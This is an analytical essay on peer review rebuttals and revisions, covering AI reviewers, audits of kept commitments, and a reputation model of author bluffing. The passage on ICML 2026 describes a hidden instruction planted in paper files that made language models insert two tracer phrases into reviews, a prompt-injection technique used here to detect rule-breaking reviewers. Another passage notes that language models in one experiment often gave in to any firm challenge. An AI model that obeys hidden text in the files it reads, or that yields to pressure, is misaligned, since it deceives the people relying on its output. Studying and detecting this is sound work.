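The best AI reviewers now find more planted errors in one reading than the medical reviewers did. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the best system in each field caught 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers. Two open-weights systems built for reviewing caught less than 3% in either field.

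The comparison with the medical reviewers is rough, because the papers and errors were different and the humans were writing ordinary reviews. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, and a system that objects to everything would find every error. Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was equivalent to about two independent votes.

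These results still raise the standard for an exchange with the author. A developer could spend the same money and expert time on a second reading, by a person or an AI system, which would give the author no chance to talk anyone out of a valid objection. As a way to find errors, the exchange is worth having only if the author's answers reveal something another reading would not.

### What a question can uncover

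Questions to the author are most promising for finding omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were pieces of information he had deleted from the papers. A reader can check a statement in the paper, but has to know what should be there to notice that something is missing. If a reviewer asks how the participants were divided into groups, the author has to describe a method, and the description may show that the groups were biased from the start.

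The same is true of a missing step in a proof. The ICLR reviewer who couldn't see where the square had gone had no specific claim to refute. Once the author writes out the algebra, the reviewer can check each line. Writing it out makes a correct proof easier to follow and forces the author of a broken one to write a false line somewhere.

Questions also bring out choices that the authors barely discussed. In 2018 ICLR accepted a paper by Andrew Saxe and colleagues that challenged the theory that a neural network first learns about its inputs and then discards the information it doesn't need. Saxe and colleagues found that many networks did not discard information in this way. Naftali Tishby, who had developed the theory, objected on the paper's public page that they had estimated the amount of information badly. The authors replied that other ways of estimating it gave the same result. The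 two sides did not agree, but readers could see that much of the dispute depended on one measurement.

An evasive answer can help a reviewer decide what to check more closely. Suppose a reviewer asks for the algebra missing from a proof, and the author replies with an intuitive explanation of why the theorem ought to be true. The reviewer still doesn't know whether the step is valid, but now has a reason to spend the next hour on it rather than on the rest of the paper. The evasion is only weak evidence of an error, since an honest author may have misunderstood the question or run out of space.

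Sometimes the author concedes. In one published NeurIPS rebuttal, the authors thanked a reviewer for finding a mistake in the last step of their proof of the paper's first theorem, and offered a repair. They needed to show that a certain matrix *A* was zero. They had already established that, for every vector *v*,

*v*ᵀ*ACA*ᵀ*v* + *v*ᵀ*ΛAA*ᵀ*v* = 0.

Here *Λ* is a diagonal matrix with positive entries *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, and *C* is a matrix for which the first term is never negative, so the second term can't be positive. If *v* is a vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, the second term equals *λᵢ* times the squared length of row *i* of *A*. Since *λᵢ* is positive, that row must be zero, and the same argument works for every row.

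This is about as good as an exchange gets. The reviewer found the exact step that was wrong, the authors agreed, and their repair is short enough to check immediately. Checking it still matters, because the authors were as confident in the first proof as in the second. The reviewer could test the repair by asking, for example, why the first term can't be negative. The authors also asked the reviewer to raise the score in return for the new proof, but it would be a mistake to raise it without reading the proof.

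An ICLR 2026 submission introduced a set of visual puzzles to test, among other things, whether AI models can find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. Its authors withdrew it after an outside researcher, Lei Yang, raised concerns on the paper's public page about errors in the puzzles' answer key. The withdrawal doesn't establish how many answers were wrong, but the case shows an advantage of open discussion, which lets people other than the assigned reviewers raise problems.

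The exchange can also show that the reviewer is wrong. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) collected cases where authors and reviewers contradicted each other, and found that authors mostly disputed concrete details such as the set-up of an experiment, an assumption in the method or the choice of comparisons. Such replies are useful when an AI checker has produced the objections. Bianchi and colleagues judged 53 of their 316 flags to be false alarms, and the papers' authors could probably have explained most of those quickly, but they could also have written equally confident replies to the other 263.

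*DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a system that automates this filtering. An AI "author" challenges each criticism of a paper, and the system tests whether the criticism has specific support in the text, but not whether the paper's claims are true. A reviewer who says that a proof contradicts its own assumptions can cite the two passages, but one who suspects that the authors left out a failed experiment has no passage to cite.

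### What a reply can hide

Authors decide how much to say about each objection. Suppose three reviewers raise twelve points in total and the author has one page to respond, as at CoRL. The author could answer eleven points well and give half a sentence to the twelfth, a possible error in the main proof. A reviewer who counts the answers will be impressed, even though the author hasn't properly answered the only point that matters for the verdict. An author can also answer an easier question than the one asked, as in the published rebuttals mentioned earlier that offered a weaker laboratory test than the reviewer had requested.

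Reviewers can make a criticism harder to evade by saying exactly where they think the error is. A question about how line 14 follows from line 13 is harder to avoid than a complaint that "the theory is unconvincing", which an author can answer in many ways. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether language models can find and locate errors planted in papers, because a general review or a score may not tell a human reader where to look.

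The reply also influences what the reviewer checks. A reviewer with two hours for a second look might use both on the author's new table and none on the pages nobody has questioned. If the pattern in the medical trials holds here, those pages could contain most of the serious errors. In the debate about Tishby's theory, agreement about how to measure information would likewise not have shown that the rest of the paper was right.

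An author's good answers can make the reviewer's verdict less accurate. A reviewer who sees five objections answered well may reasonably become more confident that the author is careful. But those answers concern errors the reviewer noticed, and the remaining errors are the kind the reviewer is bad at noticing. The problem is worse with an AI author, which can polish every answer with almost no effort.

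### Two disputed proofs

Mathematicians have had such exchanges in public, with much more expertise and patience than a conference can supply. In September 2011, Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician, announced that he could prove arithmetic inconsistent, meaning that its standard axioms lead to a contradiction such as 0 = 1. He posted an outline of the proof, and other mathematicians discussed it online.

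Nelson's argument built on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the shortest computer program that prints a given string of digits. Chaitin showed that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove, for any particular string, that the shortest program is longer than some fixed limit. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof and then print the string, contradicting the proof. Nelson wanted to carry out this reasoning inside a restricted part of arithmetic that allowed only proofs up to a certain complexity.

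The mathematician Terence Tao objected that the search might come across a proof more complex than the restriction allowed. The contradiction would then fall outside the part of arithmetic that Nelson was using. Nelson first answered that Tao was mistaken. After Tao explained the problem in more detail, Nelson agreed that his first answer had been wrong and withdrew the claim, less than a week after the announcement. Another mathematician, Daniel Tausk, had found the same error independently.

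A reviewer who gave up after Nelson's first answer would have missed his concession. The second round worked because Tao could restate the objection more precisely and both men accepted that the proof depended on that step. Nelson's concession was strong evidence that the objection was right, since he understood the argument better than anyone and had good reason to defend it. An AI author's concession would be weaker evidence if the AI tended to give in to any firm challenge, as the language models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment often did.

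The dispute about the abc conjecture went very differently. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *r* be the product of the different prime numbers that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *c* is smaller than *r*, but for 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so *r* is 6 and *c* is 9. The conjecture is that for any positive number *ε*, however small, *c* is larger than *r*^(1+*ε*) in only finitely many cases.

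In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers, more than 500 pages long, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The papers relied on a large theory he had developed, with its own vocabulary, which few other mathematicians learned. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists in related areas, went to Kyoto in March 2018 and discussed the proof with Mochizuki and a colleague for several days.

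Scholze and Stix concluded that there was a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The proof uses many copies of the same mathematical objects. They argued that one could consistently treat these copies as identical, and that the inequality Mochizuki needed then became useless. Mochizuki replied that the copies had to remain distinct and that treating them as identical had destroyed his argument. The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by his own institute. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in handling the papers. Scholze repeated the objection in a review that year.

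Both sets of critics named a specific place where they thought the proof failed. Nelson and Tao came to agree about what was wrong there, but Mochizuki never accepted that anything was missing. Nelson also wrote in terms that other logicians already knew, so people outside the discussion could check Tao's objection. In the abc dispute, outsiders first had to learn Mochizuki's theory or trust someone who had.

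Scholze and Stix disagree with the journal about whether the papers prove the conjecture, and only one side can be right. The case shows that experts can talk for several days and still disagree, even when they have narrowed the dispute to one corollary. An AI author that invents its own concepts could leave its reviewers in the same position.

### What nobody has measured

In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran and colleagues estimate that score increases after rebuttals probably helped about 20% of accepted papers. They can't say how many of those papers had a flaw that the exchange exposed or hid.

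In a small study of the BMJ, reported in a Peer Review Congress abstract, researchers rated the review process for 12 articles over 21 rounds of review. The process scored a median of 4.5 for dealing with errors in the studies themselves, but only 2 for dealing with errors in the underlying ideas. The researchers call their work preliminary. They gave one rating to everything the editors, reviewers and authors did, so the scores don't show what the authors' answers added.

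Nobody seems to have planted errors in papers and compared reviewers who read the author's replies with reviewers who spent the same time rereading the paper. The evidence that questioning authors helps find errors therefore comes mainly from individual exchanges like Tao's with Nelson.

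## Whether revisions deliver what rebuttals promise

The NeurIPS authors in the last section conceded a mistake in their proof and put the repair in their reply, where the reviewer could check it immediately. Authors often can't do this, because the reviewer has asked for an experiment that takes weeks or a proof that won't fit in the reply, so they promise the change instead.

A reviewer can raise a paper's score in response to a promised change before there is a revision to check.

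Suppose a reviewer doubts that a new method beats an older, simpler one, and the author promises to add the comparison. The author can make this promise whether or not the new method would win, and may not know the result yet. In the earlier notation, *a* and *x* are then nearly equal, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the promise about whether the paper is sound, but could learn a great deal from the comparison itself.

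Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?*, write that authors of accepted papers must follow up on the commitments in their rebuttals. They also point out that nothing in the submission process forces authors to make all the changes reviewers suggested.

### An audit of 89,000 commitments

Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, tried to measure how often authors keep these promises. A language model copied every commitment word for word from each author response. A model then received each commitment, the reviewer's comment and the final paper, and judged whether the paper contained the promised change.

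| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Commitments | 84,739 | 4,320 |
| Mean per paper | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Most in one paper | 59 | 21 |
| Judged fulfilled | 75.9% | 72.9% |

Missing experiments or comparisons were the most common kind of broken promise, at 28% of the total for ICLR and 32% for EMNLP. Missing discussion, including of the paper's limitations, came second at 16% and 18%. Missing theory or proofs made up less than 3% at each conference.

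These percentages are shares of the broken promises, and experiments were also the most common thing to promise, so they don't show that authors break promises of experiments unusually often. When the ICLR figures are combined, unkept promises of experiments come to about 7% of all commitments, or a little under one per paper.

Chen and Gurevych warn against reading the results as evidence of bad faith. Some authors run the promised experiment and get a negative or inconclusive result. Others promise too much while trying to please a reviewer, then discover this in the short time between acceptance and the camera-ready deadline. Many broken promises concern typos or reorganisation that an author could easily forget. The audit did not measure the authors' intentions or effort, or whether a given promise affected the decision.

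A negative result is an innocent reason for leaving out a promised experiment, but reviewers most need to see the experiment when its result is negative. If an author promises a comparison, finds that their method does worse, and doesn't report it, the reviewer's higher score rests on evidence that turned out to count against the paper. Chen and Gurevych recommend reporting negative results in an appendix.

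The audit also defined commitments broadly, as its instructions to the model included statements such as "We have added", which report finished work. ICLR authors can upload revisions during the discussion, so many of their 84,739 commitments may have been reports of changes they had already made. This could explain part of the gap between 11.8 and 4.1 commitments per paper. It may also make ICLR's authors look more reliable, because a change already in the paper is easy to deliver. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* labeled claims that the work is done separately from promises to do it by the camera-ready deadline, and an audit could do the same.

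Another feature of the ICLR sample has the opposite effect. Its 7,192 papers are roughly twice as many as the conference accepted that year, so about half of them probably had no camera-ready version. An author has little reason to finish the version on ICLR's website after a rejection.

### How much of the shortfall could be checking errors

To test the method, Chen and Gurevych recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to annotate 600 commitments. Other human evaluators then accepted 72.9% of the annotators' answers as correct, and three language models accepted between 74% and 78%.

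This figure measures how often the models agree with the annotators, although Chen and Gurevych treat it as accuracy. When the two disagree, either may be wrong. The annotators may not have been specialists, so the models' accuracy could be higher than this figure. The figure also doesn't separate false alarms, where the checker labels a kept promise as broken, from misses, where it labels a broken promise as kept.

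If the checker is right 75% of the time on both kept and broken promises, it would mark 25% of promises as broken even if authors had kept them all. That is slightly more than the 24.1% it marked as broken for ICLR, so its errors could account for the whole shortfall.

The checker's errors could also mean that the true percentage of broken promises is higher than 24.1. Let *F* be the false alarms and *M* the misses, each as a percentage of all commitments. The true percentage is then 24.1 − *F* + *M*. If the checker is right on 75% of commitments overall, *F* and *M* must add up to 25, but that total could be split between them in many ways.

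| False alarms (*F*) | Misses (*M*) | True share of promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| 24.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 24.1% |
| 0% | 25% | 49.1% |

The true share could be from about 1% to 49%. It matches the reported share only if the two kinds of mistake cancel out. If the checker is really right 90% of the time, the range narrows to between 14% and 34%.

Both kinds of mistake are likely. The ICLR papers averaged 28 pages, and a checker may overlook a change that the authors worded differently from the promise, moved to an appendix or put in a figure. It may also accept a token sentence as the promised discussion, or count a promise as kept when the authors ran only some of the experiments. Some promises are much easier to check. In one of Chen and Gurevych's illustrations, authors promise to test their system on a dataset called MovieCoref, and the name appears nowhere in the final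 paper.

The audit is good evidence that authors promise a lot, but weak evidence of how much they fail to deliver. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, repeats the estimate that authors leave about 25% of commitments unfulfilled, and recommends judging AI rebuttal systems partly by whether authors keep the promises made. A developer who followed this recommendation using a checker about as accurate as the audit's could easily penalise a system for promises its users had kept.

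### What authors change

Researchers can also study revisions by comparing two versions of a paper, without relying on anyone's promises.

*Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) matched reviewers' comments with authors' responses and found that authors changed the manuscript in response to 82% of the comments that called for an answer. They fixed every language problem and nearly always reworded text or discussed limitations when asked. But they made changes for only 16 of the 43 comments that suggested additional or alternative analyses, and 16 of the 31 that identified problems with the methodology. In most other cases they defended their original choices. Some of those defences were no doubt right, but revision evidently fixes problems with the writing more reliably than problems with the methods or analysis.

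Studies of quality before and after review fit this pattern. In 1994 Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 papers accepted by the *Annals of Internal Medicine* with their edited versions, using a 34-item scale that measured the quality of the reporting rather than the research. Scores rose on 33 items, mostly by small amounts. The discussion of limitations and the tone of the conclusions were among the items that improved most.

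In *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020) compared biology preprints, which are papers posted publicly, usually before journal review, with the journal versions of the same papers. They used a questionnaire about reported details such as statistical tests and the source of materials. The journal versions reported 4.7 percentage points more of the relevant items. The evaluators could usually tell from the typesetting which version they were reading, which may have influenced their answers.

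Better reporting can help a reader find a flaw, but it doesn't remove the flaw, and even the reporting often stays incomplete. *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* examined 446 reports of medical trials. The average number of sentences about limitations rose from 2.5 to 3.9, but 139 of the 202 manuscripts that had mentioned no limitations still mentioned none when published.

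### How often conclusions change

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with those of the journal versions. In more than half, the authors had slightly altered, strengthened or softened a main conclusion. Major changes were less common, appearing in 17% of the abstracts on COVID-19 and 7% of those on other subjects. Only one of the 184 journal abstracts contradicted a main conclusion of its preprint.

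Figures in other studies range from 2% to 44%. The lowest comes from *Manuscripts' Changes Tracker* (Malicki, Jerončić and colleagues, 2025), which identified 67 before-and-after studies and pooled the results of those that measured the same outcomes.

| Study | Papers | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicki and colleagues | Pooled studies, mostly medical | 2% |
| Brierley and colleagues | Preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 | 7% (major changes) |
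| Brierley and colleagues | COVID-19 preprints | 17% (major changes) |
| *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* | COVID-19 treatment and prevention studies with several versions | 24% |
| Kotanidis, Gorey and colleagues, in *Changes to Research Article Abstracts Between Submission and Publication* | Clinical trials submitted to the New England Journal of Medicine | 44% |

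The studies used different thresholds for what counts as a change. Kotanidis and colleagues, who work for the journal they studied, had physicians look for any substantive difference in the abstract's conclusion. An added warning about side effects might meet that threshold but not count as a major change for Brierley and colleagues. COVID-19 researchers were also gathering new data quickly, and a third of the changes in results in the COVID-19 intervention studies came with a change in sample size.

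None of these figures isolates the effect of review. Brierley and colleagues caution that authors may post a preprint after one journal has reviewed it, and may later revise it for reasons unrelated to review.

A low rate of change limits how many wrong conclusions revision can have fixed, though it isn't necessarily a failure, because correct conclusions should survive revision. If 10% of the papers that eventually appeared in journals had a wrong main conclusion when first submitted, changing the conclusions of 2% of the papers could have corrected at most a fifth of the wrong ones. The true percentage of wrong conclusions is unknown, and the comparisons leave out papers that never reached a journal, perhaps because reviewers found a fatal flaw.

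### eLife's verdicts on the revised text

The biology journal eLife provides more direct evidence, because it publishes an assessment of a paper's first version and of each revision. Under a model announced in 2022, it publishes every reviewed paper with its assessment instead of accepting or rejecting papers after review. The assessment describes the strength of the evidence in set terms such as "inadequate", "incomplete", "solid" and "convincing", and describes the significance of the findings separately. Authors decide whether to revise and when to declare a version final.

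Adamson and Collings's *Investigating Changes in Common Vocabulary Terms in eLife Assessments Across Versions* compared the first and final assessments of 1,291 papers. The evidence rating improved for 39% of papers and stayed the same for 58%. Of the papers whose evidence eLife first rated incomplete, 77% finished as solid or better, as did 11 of the 23 first rated inadequate.

The rating for significance stayed the same in 78% of papers, so the higher ratings for evidence don't seem to reflect assessors becoming more favourable towards the authors in general. This is some of the best evidence that revision can answer objections about whether a paper supports its claims, because the assessors judged the revised paper rather than a promise to revise it.

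The 77% probably overstates how often authors can repair weak evidence. Adamson and Collings, who both work for eLife, included only papers with a final version, which authors had declared for about half of the reviewed preprints by the end of 2024. Authors who couldn't fix their papers may have left them unfinished. The assessments are also expert opinions, so a revision that satisfied the assessors without fixing the flaw would count as an improvement.

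### Making acceptance wait for the revision

Some conferences get part of this benefit through conditional acceptance, in which authors must make specified changes before acceptance becomes final. SPLASH's *OOPSLA 2024* describes the procedure at a programming-languages conference. Authors receive a list of required revisions and submit a revised paper, an explanation of how it meets the list and, if possible, a marked-up comparison with the old version, which the same reviewers then examine. In 2018, according to SPLASH's *OOPSLA*, the conference asked for a cover letter that matched each required change to specific parts of the paper, so that a reviewer who had asked for a missing proof step, for example, could turn straight to it.

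Shepherding is usually lighter. One member of the programme committee, the shepherd, works with the authors on the agreed changes and approves the final version. USENIX dropped major revisions from its 2026 security conference and allowed at most two weeks of shepherding. That is enough time to clarify a definition, but it may not be enough to run a large experiment. USENIX also made acceptance conditional on authors sharing their code, data and other research materials or explaining why they had not. A committee checks that the materials submitted with the paper are available, which can catch a broken promise to share them but does not establish that the results are right.

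A second review takes more time than big conferences have. Asking all the original reviewers of ICLR's 5,355 accepted papers in 2026 to read the final versions would have added about 21,000 readings. Chen and Gurevych instead propose a checklist, which they estimate would cost about three cents per paper in computing. Software would list each promise, and the author would point to the passage that fulfils it, explain why the change is missing, or report that the software had made a mistake. The option to report a mistake is essential if the software is wrong as often as their test suggests. No conference has tested the idea yet, and Chen and Gurevych acknowledge that authors might respond by making vaguer promises.

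*Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) tries to keep authors from making rash promises. Its AI assistant plans a reply and, if a reviewer's objection calls for a new experiment, gives the authors a list of work to do instead of inventing a result. The claim that this reduces over-commitment rests on a few example cases, not a count of promises kept.

Under conditional acceptance, an author asked to "add a comparison with the older method" meets the condition even if their method loses the comparison. Reviewers who care about the result need to say what it must show, or be willing to change their verdict after seeing it. OOPSLA tells authors that a paper meeting the listed requirements will "very likely be accepted", which could make reviewers reluctant to change their verdict. The list also leaves out any errors that reviewers missed on first reading, and most reviewers in the medical trials missed some.

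## Reputation and repeated dealings as restraints on human authors

Reviewers take much of what authors tell them on trust. They rarely have time to rerun an experiment, and few conferences check whether the final paper contains the promised changes. An author who can't fill a gap in a proof could write that the step follows from a standard argument and hope the reviewer accepts it. Most authors presumably don't do this, and a developer who wants to copy peer review needs to know what stops them.

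Conscience keeps some authors from lying to a reviewer, even if nobody could ever find out. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk to each other did better than is theoretically possible if everyone lies whenever it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie.

Fabrication also takes work, whether or not anyone discovers it. An author who invents a table of results has to make it agree with the rest of the paper.

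An author's reputation is what other people expect of the author, given what they know about past conduct, so a bluff can damage it only if someone discovers the bluff. There must also be accountability, meaning that people can identify who made a statement, demand an explanation and impose consequences.

In what game theorists call a repeated game, people deal with each other again and again, so what someone does today can change how others treat them later. An author and a reviewer are seldom in one together, because at many conferences neither knows who the other is. But the author is in one with the research community, whose members will later decide on jobs, grants and collaborations.

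### What a bluff costs

Suppose a false reply brings the author a gain *g* now, usually a better chance of acceptance. Somebody exposes it with probability *p*, and the author then loses a good name that was worth *v* a year. The author gives next year a weight of *δ* compared with this year, the year after that a weight of *δ*², and so on. The loss from exposure is

*δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* + … = *δv*/(1 − *δ*).

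Honesty pays if

*g* < *p* × *δv*/(1 − *δ*).

If *g* is 1, *v* is 2 and *δ* is 0.9, an author who is exposed loses 18. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 0.9, which is less than *g*, so the author gains by bluffing. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is 1.8, and bluffing leaves the author worse off. The break-even chance is about 5.6%.

That calculation assumes the author expects to stay in the field indefinitely. An author who will leave soon has less to lose from a damaged reputation.

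| Years left in the field | Loss if somebody exposes the bluff | Chance of exposure needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 21% |
| 10 | 11.7 | 8.5% |
| No end in sight | 18 | 5.6% |

A professor about to retire has the same incentives as a student who plans to publish one paper and then leave research. If the chance of exposure is 10%, honesty is in an author's interest only if they have at least eight years left in research.

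Slow exposure weakens the restraint too. If a bluff takes three years to come to light, as the error in the Adam proof did, the author loses 13.1 instead of 18. With a 10% chance of exposure, the author gains on average by bluffing if exposure would take six years or more.

An author who has bluffed before also has less to lose by bluffing again. Suppose an author has bluffed in ten papers, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure. There is already a 65% chance that at least one of them will ruin the author's reputation. An eleventh bluff raises this to 69%, which adds only 0.63 to the expected loss, less than the author gains from the bluff. With a clean record, the same author would have done better to stay honest.

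If nobody rereads a reply after the decision, *p* is zero, and even an author with an excellent reputation has no reputational reason to be truthful. The reviewer may still catch a false claim during the exchange, but if the author is anonymous, being caught leads to rejection without harming their reputation.

The size of the gain also matters. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how people become credible by consistently providing accurate information, and when they benefit from exploiting that trust. In the example with a 10% chance of exposure, an author would bluff for a gain of 2 but not for a gain of 1. A long record of honesty is therefore less reassuring when an unusually important result depends on the reply, unless the result's importance also attracts enough scrutiny to raise *p*.

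All of this assumes that the author knows the reply is false. Reputation gives authors a reason to check their work before they defend it, but it can't stop them from sincerely defending a mistake they missed. It therefore lowers *x*, the rate at which replies get flawed work accepted after it was rejected, mainly when authors know about the flaw.

### What a reply is worth without a reputation behind it

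Economists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" (Farrell, 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). A listener can still learn from it, but only to the extent that the speaker wants the listener to know the truth.

Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a company that must give Sally either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would want the demanding job only if her ability were high, the company can ask her, because she gains nothing by lying. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the company will learn nothing from her answer.

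An author who wants acceptance whether or not the paper is sound is in Sally's second situation. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the general result that no equilibrium is informative if the speaker always prefers the same one of two decisions. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Such an author is equally likely to offer reassurance whether the work is sound or flawed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a rational reviewer ignores the reassurance.

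*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth. In this model, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

Suppose a paper's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the author wants the reviewer to overestimate it by 10 points. In the version of the model in Wolitzky's lecture, the author can credibly report at most whether the quality is above or below 30. The reviewer will estimate 15 after hearing "below" and 65 after hearing "above". An author whose paper deserves 20 wants an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the author admits the paper is below 30. If the author wants an overestimate of 25 points or more, even this rough report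 is not credible.

Reputation can bring the author's interests closer to the reviewer's. In the example with a 10% chance of exposure, an author who knows that a step in the proof is invalid expects to lose more by bluffing than they would gain from acceptance. Such an author would rather concede, so an author's claim that the step is valid becomes evidence even if the reviewer can't check it.

Some replies depend less on the author's reputation to be credible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Supplying the algebra for a missing proof step is close to verifiable disclosure if the reviewer works through it, because an author can't write out a correct derivation of an invalid step. A statement that five repetitions of an experiment gave the same result is closer to cheap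 talk, because the reviewer would have to repeat the experiment to test it.

Even an author who only wants acceptance may answer a comparative question honestly. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller doesn't care which good the buyer chooses, and so can credibly say which is better. Doing so raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds and leaves both better off. A reviewer might similarly learn something by asking which of two proofs of a theorem the author trusts more. Wolitzky warns that such honesty may be fragile, because even a slight preference for one answer could determine what the speaker says.

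### What exposure has cost scientists

Retractions provide the best evidence of how much a damaged reputation hurts an author. A journal retracts, or withdraws, a published paper because of misconduct or an honest mistake. The damage to the author's reputation should show in how other scientists treat the author's earlier, unretracted papers.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined 667 retracted papers by authors with no other retraction. It compared 45,039 earlier papers by the same authors with papers from the same field and year that had similar citation histories up to the retraction. Citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the comparison papers. The authors had about 26 earlier papers each, so these small losses added up to roughly as many citations as the retracted paper lost.

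The penalty depended heavily on who reported the problem. If the authors had not reported it themselves, each of their earlier papers received 4.7% fewer citations in the first two years and 12.5% fewer after five years or more. If they had, there was no statistically significant loss. Citations to the retracted papers eventually fell by more than 80% in both cases, so readers had not simply overlooked the self-reported retractions.

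Lu and colleagues suggest that scientists may reward people who correct their own mistakes, but also that authors may mostly report errors that are innocuous or easy to explain. The second possibility matters for bluffing because an author who admits to having known about a calculation error when answering a reviewer can't count on being forgiven, as they might be for the error alone.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found a similar drop, averaging 10%, in citations to faculty members' earlier work after a retraction. When the cause was fraud or misconduct, the drop was larger for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones, but the two groups fared alike after an honest mistake. Azoulay and colleagues think the overall drop fits the idea that other scientists inferred the author's work had been mediocre all along. On this explanation, citations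 fall because readers become less willing to rely on the author's papers, even if nobody sets out to punish the author.

These losses are much smaller than the one in the worked example, where exposure destroyed the whole value of an author's reputation. If exposure instead permanently removes 12.5% of that value, the loss falls from 18 to 2.25, and deterring a bluff takes a 44% chance of exposure. This estimate probably understates the restraint, because citations to old papers are only part of what a reputation is worth. An author caught in serious misconduct may also lose a job, a grant or the chance to publish again.

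Neither study followed authors who made a false statement only in a reply to a reviewer. Such a bluff is harder to discover than a false result in a published paper, and the penalty for it may be smaller or larger.

### How conferences strengthen or weaken the restraint

Anonymous reviewing hides the author's name during the exchange, so a reviewer can't place more trust in an author known to be careful or less in one with a history of exaggeration. The author may still have a reason to be honest if the name and the reply both become public later.

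ICLR publishes every discussion thread and names the authors once reviewing ends, even if it has rejected the paper. Its chairs consider this especially valuable now that AI tools can produce papers so easily. They argue that authors who ask other people to spend time on a paper should be willing to associate themselves with it publicly whatever the outcome. If an ICLR author bluffs in a rebuttal, a rival, a future employer or a researcher writing a later paper may find it. At venues that keep rebuttals confidential, the risk of exposure mostly ends with the decision.

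Naming authors has less effect on people who have no reputation yet. ICLR estimates that about 20% of the submissions to its 2026 meeting had no author qualified to serve as a reviewer. For 2027 it allows each author only one such paper. The chairs introduced the limit to save reviewers' time and encourage better work, but it may also encourage honesty, since newcomers with a single submission have more to lose if the conference throws it out. But the chairs acknowledge that the limit also gives established researchers an incentive to offer "gift authorships" on work they didn't contribute to, which would put trusted names on claims those researchers may never have checked.

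Conferences can also impose a penalty directly, without waiting for other scientists to lose trust in the author. If the penalty is worth *K*, honesty pays when

*g* < *p* × (*K* + *δv*/(1 − *δ*)).

For an author about to leave the field, *K* may be almost the whole cost of getting caught.

In its 2026 rules, ICLR made authors responsible for anything a language model wrote for them and threatened punitive measures for false or misleading claims and invented data. The rules were easiest to enforce against references to papers that don't exist. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs examined the flagged references and the programme chairs checked them all again. At least three people looked at each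 suspect paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference, and authors could appeal.

Ordinary reviewing would have missed many of these invented citations. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report scanning 300 of the submissions and finding more than 50 invented citations, each of which three to five reviewers had missed. GPTZero sells the tool they used, so it has an interest in a high count, but the result is plausible because few reviewers look up every reference. Software that checks every reference sharply raises *p* for invented citations, but it doesn't catch an author who describes a real paper wrongly or claims that an invalid step is standard.

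ICML imposed a heavier penalty in 2026, though for misconduct in reviewing rather than for false replies. It requires many authors, called reciprocal reviewers, to review other papers in return for having their own considered. Some had agreed not to use language models in their reviews. To catch those who did anyway, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

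Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML's detection method identified 795 reviews, by 506 people, that broke its rules on LLM use, and that the organisers checked each case by hand. ICML then rejected the 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, for which 398 of these people were the designated reciprocal reviewers. The organisers punished people for breaking a rule they had accepted, and did not judge the quality of the reviews. They acknowledged that the method probably caught only the most careless.

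A rejection of this kind can deter an author who has good work to lose. ICML rejected papers that might have succeeded on their merits, whereas an author whose paper would fail without a bluff loses little if the conference rejects it for bluffing. A conference could punish false replies the same way, by rejecting all of an offender's submissions. It would first have to establish that the author had lied rather than made a mistake, which is much harder than finding two hidden phrases.

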